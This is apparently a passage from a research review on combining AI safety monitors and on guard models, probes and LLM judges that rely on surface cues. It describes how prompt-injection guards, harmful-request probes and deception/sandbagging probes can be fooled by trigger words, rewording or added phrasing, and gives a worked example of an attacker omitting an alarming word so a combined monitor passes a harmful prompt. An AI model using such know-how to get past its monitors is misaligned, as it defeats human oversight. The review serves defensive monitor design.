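A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the real frequencies. If it gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% chance of flu, about 100 of them should have flu. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, because once they classify the training examples correctly they can still improve their training score by making every probability more extreme.

Kumar and colleagues corrected this with a form of temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They chose each model's constant so that the model's average confidence on familiar data equalled its accuracy there. Dividing all of a model's scores by the same number never changes which label scores highest, but it changes how much the model counts in a combination.

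Suppose a standard model gives a prompt a 98% chance of being harmless and a robust model gives it a 12% chance. The average is 55%, so the prompt passes. If the standard model is right only 80% of the time when it is that confident, calibration lowers its estimate to 80%. The average is then 46%, and the prompt triggers an alarm. Without calibration, the more overconfident model tends to determine the result when the two disagree, whether or not it is more accurate.

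Across all 14 shifted sets, the calibrated combination averaged 74.7% accuracy and an uncalibrated one 73.1%. The difference was much larger when the models learned from sketches and then classified photos (86.1% against 78.7%). Kumar and colleagues also tried choosing the two models' weights to maximise accuracy on familiar data, but this averaged only 72.1% on shifted data. *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) identifies the same problem in standard methods for combining models, which fit the weights to one fixed set of conditions.

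Calibrating a model on familiar data does not make it calibrated on other data. Expected calibration error, the usual measure, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It rose from 1.6 percentage points on familiar data to 11.3 on shifted data for the standard models, and from 2.3 to 6.8 for the robust ones. On African land cover, the standard model was about five points less accurate than the robust one but six points more confident. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) later found the same problem in satellite-image models, where temperature scaling on clean images barely changed the calibration error under heavy cloud (0.400 before, 0.403 after).

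Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, support Kumar and colleagues' choice to calibrate each model before combining them. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including reading X-rays and mammograms from unfamiliar scanners. Calibrating the models first gave better calibration on shifted data than calibrating the combination. Methods that improved calibration on shifted data often made it worse on familiar data.

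### When adding the evidence is right

Kumar and colleagues prove that a simple sum is the best possible combination on familiar data if the models are calibrated and their outputs are independent given the label. Independence here means that, among bad cases, one model's score tells you nothing about the other's, and likewise among good cases. For two labels and two monitors A and B, the rule is

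log-odds(bad | A and B) = log-odds(bad | A) + log-odds(bad | B) − log-odds(bad)

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The last term is the log-odds of the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad. Each monitor's probability already takes the base rate into account, so adding the two monitors' log-odds counts it twice, and the formula subtracts one copy. If half of all cases are bad, the term is zero, and two monitors that each give 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, combine to 16 to 1, or 94%.

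If B copies A, the combined probability should still be 80%, and adding the log-odds overstates the evidence. Shared difficulty, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, has a milder version of this effect. Kumar and colleagues averaged the probabilities in their experiments and found this slightly more reliable on shifted data than adding log-odds.

### The mixed pair against two robust models

On six of the datasets, Kumar and colleagues also tested pairs of the same kind, two standard models or two robust ones, all calibrated.

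| Average accuracy, six datasets | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard models | 90.7% | 68.8% |
| Two robust models | 89.7% | 76.2% |
| One of each | 91.8% | 76.5% |

On shifted data, the mixed pair scored only 0.3 points higher than the pair of robust models, which did better on three of the six datasets.

| Shift | Two robust models lead two standard ones by | Mixed pair leads two robust models by |
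|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, different image collection | 1.6 points | 2.2 points |
| 30 broad categories, new subtypes | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Land cover, Africa | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 17 animal groups, new species | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| Portraits, people wearing hats | 4.3 | −0.4 |
| Photos after training on sketches | 29.6 | −1.4 |

Pairing with a standard model helped less the further the standard models fell behind on shifted data. Several of these differences are within the margin of error, and there are only six datasets, but the order is what we would expect if a shortcut-reliant partner helps only while its cue still carries some information.

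The standard model was clearly more accurate than the robust one on familiar data for only three of the six datasets, the first three in the table. For all three, two standard models beat the mixed pair on that data by 0.3 to 0.7 points. The mixed pair was a good compromise when the researchers did not know which kind of data would arrive, but two models of the same type were often slightly better for either kind alone.

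### Missing, weaker and reversed cues

In Kumar and colleagues' theory, a cue can change in three ways. It can disappear, so that the standard model favors no label, or it can weaken, which lowers both models' confidence in proportion. In both cases the combination is at least as accurate as either model alone, provided the other assumptions hold. The cue can also reverse and point to the wrong label, in which case the combination is less accurate than the robust model but more accurate than the standard one.

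The remaining three test sets have reversed cues. In one, a classifier must label online comments as toxic or non-toxic. Comments that mention a Christian identity tend to be non-toxic in the familiar part of the set and toxic in the shifted part. Another shows water birds in front of land and land birds in front of water. For these sets, Kumar and colleagues report accuracy on the combination of cue and label that each model handles worst. The standard models averaged 61% and the robust models 83%. The published averages imply about 75% for the calibrated combination, so adding the standard model to the robust one lowered accuracy by about eight points.

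The toxic comments also show that tuning on familiar data can make a combination much worse than the robust model alone. The standard model was right on 92.8% of familiar comments and the robust one on 86.3%, so tuning favoured the standard model. On the worst group of shifted comments, the tuned combination scored 60.3% and the robust model alone scored 84.2%. With the birds, the robust model did better on familiar pictures too, and the tuned combination exactly matched it on shifted ones. Tuning weights this way is safe only if the robust monitor already scores better in ordinary tests.

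### Many different shortcuts

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) proposes combining models that use different shortcuts, rather than pairing a model that uses a shortcut with one that avoids it. When the shortcuts fail, the models make different mistakes, which can cancel out.

In their example, two models tell dogs, cows and camels apart. Both use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other also uses the fur. In training, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. The test image shows a dog with brown fur standing on grass.

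| Score | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each model is wrong on its own, but averaging their scores gives the correct answer, dog, which both models ranked second. A vote could not produce this result because it counts only each model's first choice, which was cow for one and camel for the other.

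The effect also occurs in practice. Lin and colleagues studied a model made by averaging the parameters of CLIP with those of a copy trained further on ImageNet, a large photo collection. On five shifted versions of ImageNet, mean accuracy was 58.1% for the original, 53.8% for the copy and 63.0% for the averaged model. For a substantial share of the pictures that the averaged model got right, both other models were wrong.

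In Lin and colleagues' theory, the benefit of combining models grows with the number of cues. Suppose each of two models uses two reliable features and three shortcuts, and the models have none in common. One model can fail when all three of its shortcuts point to the same wrong label. The combination has four reliable features and six shortcuts, and fails only when at least five of the six shortcuts agree on a wrong label. If each shortcut has a 90% chance of being scrambled in the new setting, their formulas give an error rate of 8.1% for one model and 2.7% for the combination.

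The test used pictures of digits with 32 coloured patches, each a separate shortcut. Two networks that differed only in their random starting values scored about 71% and 72% at a moderate shift, and 79% combined. At the most severe shift, they scored 26% and 27%, and 29% combined. When the pictures had only one coloured cue, both networks learned it and combining them helped little.

The argument does not carry over easily to monitors, which usually choose between two labels. If both monitors put the chance of harm below 50%, their average is also below 50%. But if harm is rare and the operator corrects for the base rate, two monitors that would each miss a harmful prompt can still catch it together. Suppose 1% of prompts are harmful and two independent monitors each give a prompt a 20% chance of being harmful. Either monitor alone would pass the prompt at a 50% threshold, but the log-odds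 formula gives a combined chance of 86%, because each estimate is 20 times the base rate. If one monitor largely copies the other, the true figure is close to 20%.

Getting models to use different shortcuts is also difficult. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) reports that small classifiers that read the same fixed network and learn from the same labels can make highly correlated predictions, even when they start from different values. Several probes on one model's activations share this setup. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports more encouraging results for separate models, with groups of small language models beating larger single ones on shifted data. But training on difficult examples to force diversity either led to the same solutions as random starts or ran into spurious correlations.

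Lin and colleagues also found two conditions that a mixed pair must meet. One is that neither model is much weaker than the other. In their theory, a model that has learned no reliable features can make the pair perform worse than the better model alone. General-purpose models can be very weak on specialised tasks. In *StarFT* (2025), a CLIP-style model not trained for the task identified only 8.7% of animals in photos from wildlife cameras.

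The other condition is that the two models have similar confidence. On the hardest version of ImageNet, the retrained model was right 37% of the time, but its average confidence was above 70%. Temperature scaling on familiar data, as in Kumar and colleagues' method, did not fix this. Lin and colleagues instead discouraged extreme confidence during training by softening the labels and blending pairs of images. This raised the averaged model's accuracy on shifted data from 63.0% to 64.9%.

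### Relearning what the cue means

A reversed cue is still informative. If a colour that used to indicate one label now indicates the other nine times in ten, a model that knew about the change could still use the colour to predict the label well. Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, show how to learn what the cue now indicates without any correct labels from the new setting. They use a robust predictor, which they call stable, to label new data, then train a second classifier to predict those labels from the unstable cue.

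The stable predictor makes mistakes, so the second classifier learns a blurred version of the truth. The method removes the blur with a formula. Let ε₁ be the share of bad cases that the stable predictor labels bad, and ε₀ the share of good cases that it labels good. Then

P(bad | cue) = (P(labelled bad | cue) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

If both shares are 70% and the stable predictor labels 62% of cases with a certain word as bad, the true share of bad cases among them is (0.62 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.40, or 80%. The cue can therefore become more accurate than the predictor that supplied the labels. The final step adds the two predictions in log-odds and subtracts the base rate, as in the formula above.

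The method needs a calibrated stable predictor that is better than chance, and enough unlabelled data from the new setting. It also requires the cue and the stable features to be independent given the label. Otherwise the stable predictor's mistakes could be more common when the cue is present, and the second classifier would learn this pattern as if it were information about the label.

Eastwood and colleagues tested it on coloured digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. The colours were misleading in the new setting. A standard model scored 27.9%, the stable predictor 70.6% and the full method 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a model trained with correct labels from the new setting. The method also worked on one artificial dataset that broke the independence condition. Relearning added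 two to three points on drawings, paintings, cartoons and photos of the same objects, but had no clear advantage over other methods on tissue slides from different hospitals. *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (2024) applies the same steps to graph data.

An operator could use this to refit a lightweight word filter every week from the verdicts of a more careful monitor. The independence condition would matter much more than in the experiments, because harm is rare. Suppose 1% of prompts are harmful, and the careful monitor catches 85% of them and flags 5% of harmless prompts. Suppose also that a word unrelated to harm raises the monitor's false-alarm rate from 5% to 7%. The formula would then estimate that 3.5% of prompts containing the word are harmful, when the true share is 1%. The refitted filter would treat an irrelevant word as a warning sign because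 of the careful monitor's error.

### From balanced labels to rare threats

Most of these experiments report accuracy, which combines misses and false alarms into one number. On a test where half the prompts are harmful, a monitor with 95% accuracy might miss 10% of harmful prompts and flag no harmless ones, or catch every harmful prompt and flag 10% of harmless ones. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, the second monitor flags about 100 harmless prompts for each harmful one. The 2.2-point gain over the robust model in Kumar and colleagues' average could come from fewer misses or fewer false alarms.

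Their theory also assumes that each label is as common in the shifted data as in the familiar data. They warn that if these proportions change a lot, the combination may do worse than the robust model alone. A developer who calibrates monitors on a half-harmful dataset and then deploys them where harm is rare makes such a change. If the combination adds log-odds, correcting for the new base rate shifts every score by the same constant, so moving the alarm threshold is enough. If it averages probabilities, the correction can change which cases look most suspicious. For example, scores of 50% and 50% have a higher average than scores of 90% and 5% before the correction. After adjustment to a base rate of one in a thousand, the first pair averages 0.1% and the second about 0.45%. Averaging then behaves much like the any-alarm rule, because the larger of two small probabilities largely determines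 the average.

Detecting pictures that belong to none of a classifier's known categories is closer to monitoring. *COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi et al., 2025) does this by averaging the probabilities of a standard classifier, CLIP without further training, and a linear probe on CLIP's internal features. Each was strong in some settings and weak in others. CLIP, for example, did well on ordinary photos but poorly on textures and satellite images, where a small classifier trained for the task could beat it. The combination outperformed earlier methods on standard tests. It flags a picture when no category gets a high average probability, so it can also raise an alarm when its members confidently disagree, such as when one is sure of a cat and another is sure of a dog.

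### When someone changes the cue

Nobody chose the shifts in these experiments to fool the combination, but *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar pair against deliberate attacks, which alter an image too slightly for a person to see. Under attack, a standard model is often very confident in a wrong answer, sometimes more confident than in its correct answers on unaltered images. The pair can therefore resist attacks only if the robust model has at least half the weight.

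MixedNUTS treats the standard model's answer as fully confident and adjusts the robust model's scores to widen the gap between its confident and hesitant answers. If the robust model has 60% of the weight, its answer wins when it scores its first choice more than 67 percentage points above the standard model's choice. Otherwise the standard model's answer usually stands. This works because robust models tend to be more confident when they are right, even under attack. On one 100-category image set, the pair was 7.86 percentage points more accurate than the best robust model alone on untouched images and only 0.87 points less accurate on attacked ones. But the robust model had been trained to handle this kind of attack, and the changes to the images had a fixed maximum size, a limit that doesn't apply to a person rewording a harmful request.

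Rewording a prompt can also make a missing cue misleading. In Kumar and colleagues' theory, a standard model favors neither class when its cue is missing, but a monitor that looks for alarming words treats their absence as a sign of harmlessness. Suppose that, in a balanced training set, an alarming word appears in 80% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones. A prompt without it is then about five times as likely to be harmless as harmful. If an attacker leaves the word out and a robust monitor still gives the prompt a 75% chance of being harmful, adding the two monitors' log-odds lowers that chance to 39%, and averaging their probabilities lowers it to 46%. Both results are below a 50% threshold, so the prompt passes, although the robust monitor alone would have stopped it. The any-alarm rule would also have stopped it, but that rule raises an alarm for every harmless prompt that contains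 the word.

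## Guard models and probes that learned surface cues

Kumar and colleagues knew which of their models relied on shortcuts because they had trained or chosen them that way. An operator who downloads a guard model usually doesn't know this. The operator can read a rule layer's cues in its patterns, but has to test a guard model, probe or judge to find out what it responds to. Deliberately pairing the two kinds of monitor makes sense only if real monitors rely on cues that testers can identify, and if developers can make a monitor ignore those cues without ruining it. There is strong evidence that monitors rely on such cues, but the evidence on removing that reliance is more mixed.

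### Defences against prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that an AI system will read, such as a web page, to make the system obey them instead of its operator. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether defences against these attacks respond to the position of text in a prompt, particular words and unfamiliar topics (*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*). All their test prompts were harmless, so every refusal was a false alarm.

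Researchers isolated the effect of position by putting two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. They gave these prompts to Llama 3 and Mistral models before and after two kinds of training against prompt injection, StruQ and SecAlign. On questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, Llama 3 with StruQ refused 6% of first questions and 90% of second ones. Mistral with SecAlign refused 1% and 90%. Without the extra training, neither model refused more than 4% in either position. Injected instructions tend to come late in the prompts used for such training, so the models apparently learned to treat later text as suspect. These are defended models, not separate monitors, but a guard model trained on similar examples could learn the same pattern.

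Li and colleagues tested five guard models on trigger words, which are words common in attacks, such as "override". They compared about 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts with 113 harmless prompts that contained trigger words, then removed those words from the 113 prompts.

| Share of harmless prompts flagged | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
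| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last column is the best evidence because it compares the same prompts with and without the trigger words. Removing the words lowered ProtectAI v2's false-alarm rate by 30 percentage points, so this guard clearly relied on them. Lakera Guard flagged 49 points more of the trigger-word prompts than of the ordinary ones, but removing the words lowered its rate by only about 11 points. Something else about those prompts must have caused most of its false alarms. Deepset flagged nearly everything with or without the words.

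The evidence on unfamiliar topics is weaker. Li and colleagues found that accuracy fell after the training on science, mathematics and general knowledge questions, which differ from the defences' training data. But they did not directly compare familiar with unfamiliar topics, and three of their four average scores match those from the two-question prompts, so much of the fall could come from refused second questions. The defended models refused at most 6% of first questions on MMLU, but their accuracy on first questions was 8 to 16 points lower than before the training. The training therefore seems to have made the models worse at unfamiliar questions without making them refuse many.

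### Probes for harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes trained to recognise harmful requests produced misses as well as false alarms. The probes read activations from seven language models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. They were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the collections used in training, but missed between 57% and 100% of the prompts in two new collections of harmful prompts.

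A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was almost as accurate as the probes on familiar data, usually scoring above 95%. Surface cues were therefore enough to solve the task, but the probes might not have used them. To test whether they did, Wang and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts to ask for something innocent, such as how to make bread instead of a bomb, while keeping the same grammar and length. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts. When the researchers rephrased the innocent requests in a different style, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of those tested.

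The probes had therefore learned how harmful requests in the training data were phrased. They had also learned to respond to alarming words, and flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include a question about killing a Python process. Each probe was trained on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, so it could use any difference in style between them as a shortcut. More varied training data might have produced better probes.

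### Probes for deception

A probe can fail on new data even when the activations contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on one eight-billion-parameter Llama model to tell deceptive responses from honest ones, using role-playing scenarios as training examples. They tested the probes on two settings in which a model may lie about insider trading, called Confirm and Report, and on one in which a model may sandbag, or deliberately perform badly.

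They measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so a low value means the ranking itself is poor. Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures, by contrast, could have fallen partly because the old threshold no longer suited the new prompts.

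The role-playing probe scored 0.874 on Confirm, 0.706 on Report and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then reduced the activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-playing activations varied most. Probes trained on only these components, using examples from the test settings, scored 0.936 and 0.950 on the insider-trading tests and 0.869 on sandbagging. The reduced activations therefore contained the needed information, but the probe trained on role-play had learned a direction that did not carry over to the tests.

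Yoo and Skapars used labelled examples from each test setting to pick a much smaller set of components that helped most, between 8 and 15 on average, and then trained the probe on those components using role-play alone. This raised AUROC to 0.929 on Report and 0.832 on sandbagging. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations.

Operators rarely have labelled examples of the deception that will appear in use. Yoo and Skapars therefore asked a language model to describe each component from the role-playing responses that scored highest and lowest on it, and to rate how well the component would generalise. A probe restricted to the 19 best-rated components reached 0.881 on Report, closing 78% of the gap to 0.929, but only 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 25% of the gap there. The method is a promising way to build a shortcut-avoiding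 probe from ordinary training data, but the evidence comes from one model and one training set, and the weakest result was on the least familiar kind of deception.

### Judges that do not mention the cue

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether the reasons a judge gives for its verdicts make its shortcuts easy to spot. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded, compared 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and explained their choices. The researchers labelled each text with an author or a date of writing, then swapped the labels and left everything else unchanged.

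GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other was labelled 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Gemini chose it 58% and 42% of the time. GPT-4o also preferred answers labelled as an expert's to answers of unknown origin, and Gemini preferred stories labelled as human to those labelled as machine-written, by 22 points. Some other differences were only 3 to 7 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs. The judges explained their choices by citing qualities such as clarity and completeness, and never mentioned the labels.

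These judges compared quality rather than looking for danger, and a date can be a sensible clue when a question concerns changing facts. Even so, Marioriyad and colleagues show that reading a judge's stated reasons is a poor way to find its shortcuts. Changing the cue and counting how many verdicts change works better. Knowing the right answers also helps, because without them a consistency check cannot separate a biased verdict from one that was wrong anyway, as *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) points out.

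### Testing for cues that nobody suspected

All of these tests depend on someone guessing the cue. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the guessing for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The system keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate portions of the training data. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often on texts that match the pattern but have a different label.

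The last step is a causal test of whether the classifier uses the pattern. Another language model edits the text to remove the pattern while preserving the meaning, the program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a third model checks that the meaning is unchanged. If the classifier's probability for the associated label reliably falls after the edits, the classifier was using the pattern. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

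Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ten patterns passed the statistical checks. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six, although both had learned from the same data. The odds of a contradiction were ten times higher when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", yet neither model relied on this pattern. In film reviews, the system found words that predicted whether a review was positive, but none of the 13 patterns it could test was a shortcut.

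A tester can therefore know that a particular model relies on a particular cue, but not from the training data alone. It is much harder to know that a monitor avoids shortcuts in general. UNMASK only finds patterns that a short program can express, so it would miss a shortcut based on topic or tone. Editing out one pattern can also change others, which makes the effect of a single cue look larger than it is.

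### Suppressing a learned cue

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) used training data to find a shortcut in guard models, then repaired it. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 responses to harmful prompts contained a certain kind of wording, all labeled "harmless". The researchers added such wording to harmful responses without changing the harmful content. For 37.7% of these responses, at least one of three versions changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless. Adding neutral sentences instead changed the verdict for 0.7%.

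The repair switches off some of the guard's attention heads and neurons without changing its weights. To choose which ones, the method sorts them into two groups. One group has to reproduce the guard's verdicts on ordinary examples, and the other has to reproduce its mistaken verdicts on 300 examples it misjudged because of their wording. A penalty keeps the second group small, and that group is the one switched off. Across seven guards, this disabled between 0.7% and 8.6% of the heads and neurons. The average share of harmful responses for which the wording changed the verdict fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. The repair also worked on two other datasets, where the averages fell from 20.35% to 4.14% and from 17% to 4%.

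Ordinary performance looks almost unchanged, with an average F1 score of 75.26 before and 74.96 after. But F1 can stay about the same when misses and false alarms shift in opposite directions. The published scores and the number of test cases are enough to calculate how many harmless responses each guard flagged.

| Guard, parameters in billions | Verdict changed by the wording, before → after | Harmless responses flagged, before → after |
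|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7 | 37.7% → 2.9% | 2.1% → 3.3% |
| GuardReasoner, 1 | 21.7% → 11.7% | 3.0% → 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner, 8 | 16.0% → 8.5% | 3.0% → 3.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 | 18.1% → 0.4% | 5.6% → 11.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 | 6.4% → 0.4% | 2.6% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 | 8.9% → 0.4% | 4.8% → 5.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 | 6.0% → 0.0% | 4.9% → 5.1% |

On average, the repaired guards flagged 5.8% of harmless responses, up from 3.7%, and caught 76.7% of unaltered harmful responses, up from 71.6%. They were more likely to call a response harmful, which by itself would make them harder to fool. Lowering the alarm threshold might therefore produce some of the same improvement, especially for Llama Guard 3. The larger GuardReasoner and Qwen3Guard models are better evidence that developers can remove a shortcut without many extra false alarms, because they improved with hardly any.

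Five of the guards also perform a second labelling task, where the same wording is a legitimate clue. Their average recall on that task (the share of relevant cases they found) fell only from 98.9% to 96.9%. Much of what the guards needed to recognise the wording was evidently separate from what made them misjudge harm.

After the repair, an operator has two versions of the same guard, one of which relies more on shortcuts. Whether running both is worthwhile depends on how often both miss the same case, which their separate recall figures do not show.

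### Other repairs and their costs

Developers can also try to prevent a shortcut by broadening the training data. Aegis2, another dataset for guards, includes 5,200 synthetic safe responses that handle harmful prompts in varied ways. Feng and colleagues tested two guards trained on it or on data derived from it. The wording changed their verdicts on 5.6% and 4.9% of harmful responses, only slightly more than the 5.3% and 3.6% changed by neutral sentences. This training apparently prevented most of the problem, though only two guards had it and they may differ from the others in other ways.

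Another method is to add counterfactual examples, which contain a cue but have the opposite of its usual label. *InjecGuard* (2024) ranks words by how much more prominent they are in attacks than in harmless text, then uses language models to write harmless sentences containing the top-ranked words. *CAPTURE* (2025) places the words in realistic settings, such as requests to a programming assistant, and trains a separate guard for each of three subjects. Li and colleagues also recommend counterfactual examples, but say it remains unclear how these examples affect the balance between stopping attacks and serving harmless users.

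A judge can sometimes be corrected without retraining. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) compares two methods: a prompt that warns the judge about a bias, and a critique of the verdict, by the judge or a separate model, before judging again. Its tests include wrong answers with invented citations, confident phrasing or professional formatting. A warning needs only one pass, but someone must already know which bias to name.

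Developers can also remove a feature from a model's activations. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with reward models, which score responses during the training of other models. They averaged the activations for examples with a feature, such as long answers, and for matching examples without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p. Each activation vector h then becomes

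h − (p·h)p

which removes the part of h that lies along p. This reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers, without a significant loss of accuracy on a standard benchmark. It did not work well for sycophancy, the tendency to favour agreement with the user, or for preferences about writing style. A cue that a single direction doesn't capture needs a different repair.

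Removing shortcuts can also destroy useful information. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions for BERT's confirmed shortcuts, its accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs fell by about 15 points. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) found that penalising reliance on shortcuts during training can also suppress the features that really determine the label.

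A gentler method worked better for BERT on toxic comments. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only its final layer, on examples chosen so that each cue appeared equally often with each label. When comments were grouped by label and identity mentioned, accuracy on the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%, which seems tolerable. But a different repair method using the same cues missed more toxic comments about each of the eight identities, and wrongly flagged fewer harmless ones, than it did using cues from a simple word count. For a safety monitor, fewer false alarms may not justify the extra misses.

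### When another shortcut takes over

Removing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) showed this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, using the task of telling city cars from country cars in pictures. In the training data, both the background and a nearby object matched the type of car 95% of the time. An ordinary classifier lost 15 points of accuracy when only the background was misleading and 11 points when only the object was.

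The researchers then tried four repairs that used labels for only one of the cues. Each repair made the other cue 1.2 to 3.9 times as harmful. In the worst case, a classifier that no longer depended on the object lost 60 points when the background was misleading. Using labels for both cues prevented this, but accuracy on familiar pictures fell from 97.6% to between 71.1% and 91.6%.

The researchers' own solution was a small ensemble that trains several final layers on the same network, each on pictures altered to disrupt one cue. Another classifier sets how much weight each layer gets. Accuracy on familiar pictures was 96.7%, and misleading backgrounds or objects each lowered it by less than three points. This suggests that combining several partial repairs can sacrifice less accuracy than forcing one classifier to ignore every cue, provided the developers know which cues to disrupt.

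Correcting a bias can also create the opposite one. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models penalise long answers after their developers curated the training data to remove a preference for length. These models sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. An operator would be wrong to assume that such a model ignores length just because it no longer favours long answers.

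In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when another model learns from a repaired reward. They trained a small Llama model with a penalty for length, and its average response fell from 204 tokens (pieces of words) to 170. But its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty caused neither change. The reward model also favoured confident answers, so the trained model had shifted from scoring well through length to scoring well through confidence.

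They prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a successful repair from one that redirects the trained model to another shortcut, because the difference appears only in the responses the model learns to produce. One published length correction looked successful across all prompts together, where it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, it left three of the four most advanced reward models with a stronger length bias than before, now in the opposite direction. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such repairs, and none reported enough evidence to rule out a new shortcut.

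Monitors come under pressure when attackers adapt to them or a developer trains a model against them. A monitor repaired so that it no longer reacts to alarming words may rely more on phrasing or position. If its shortcut-reliant partner uses those cues too, an attacker who changes them can get past both. Testers should therefore write new attacks against the repaired monitor that test other cues as well as alarming words, and count how many get past both monitors.

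## Panels of language-model judges

An operator who cannot tell which cues a judge relies on may add more judges, preferably from different companies, and let them vote. The judges are all large language models that read the same text and answer the same question, so the panel contains only one kind of monitor. The experiments on panels show how much independence an operator gains by changing only the model. None of them sorted judges by their reliance on shortcuts.

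### How often models share a mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. They used two sets of answers, one from 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and the other from 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

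When two models were both wrong on a HELM question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong answers, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Even models with nothing in common would agree more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

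Two models from the same developer chose the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these links. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so 13.5 points more often than two average models. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

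These percentages do not carry over directly to monitors that answer yes or no, since two of those that are both wrong about a case always give the same verdict. The joint miss rate matters more for them, and the résumé data come a little closer to measuring it. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who used various models to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas independent choices would have left out 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. The 20% is not an error rate, because some of those applicants were surely a poor fit, but twenty separate opinions would hardly have rejected the same applicants so often.

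### Similarity beyond accuracy

Accurate models agree a great deal simply because both are right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions, and two with 50% accuracy on only 25%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore use a version of kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, that also reflects which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are:

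κₚ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the observed agreement, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each answer option, add up the products, and average over all questions. This is how often the models would agree if each drew its answers at random from its own probabilities. The expected agreement, for questions with m options, is

p̄₁·p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)·(1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1)

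where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The second term assumes that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

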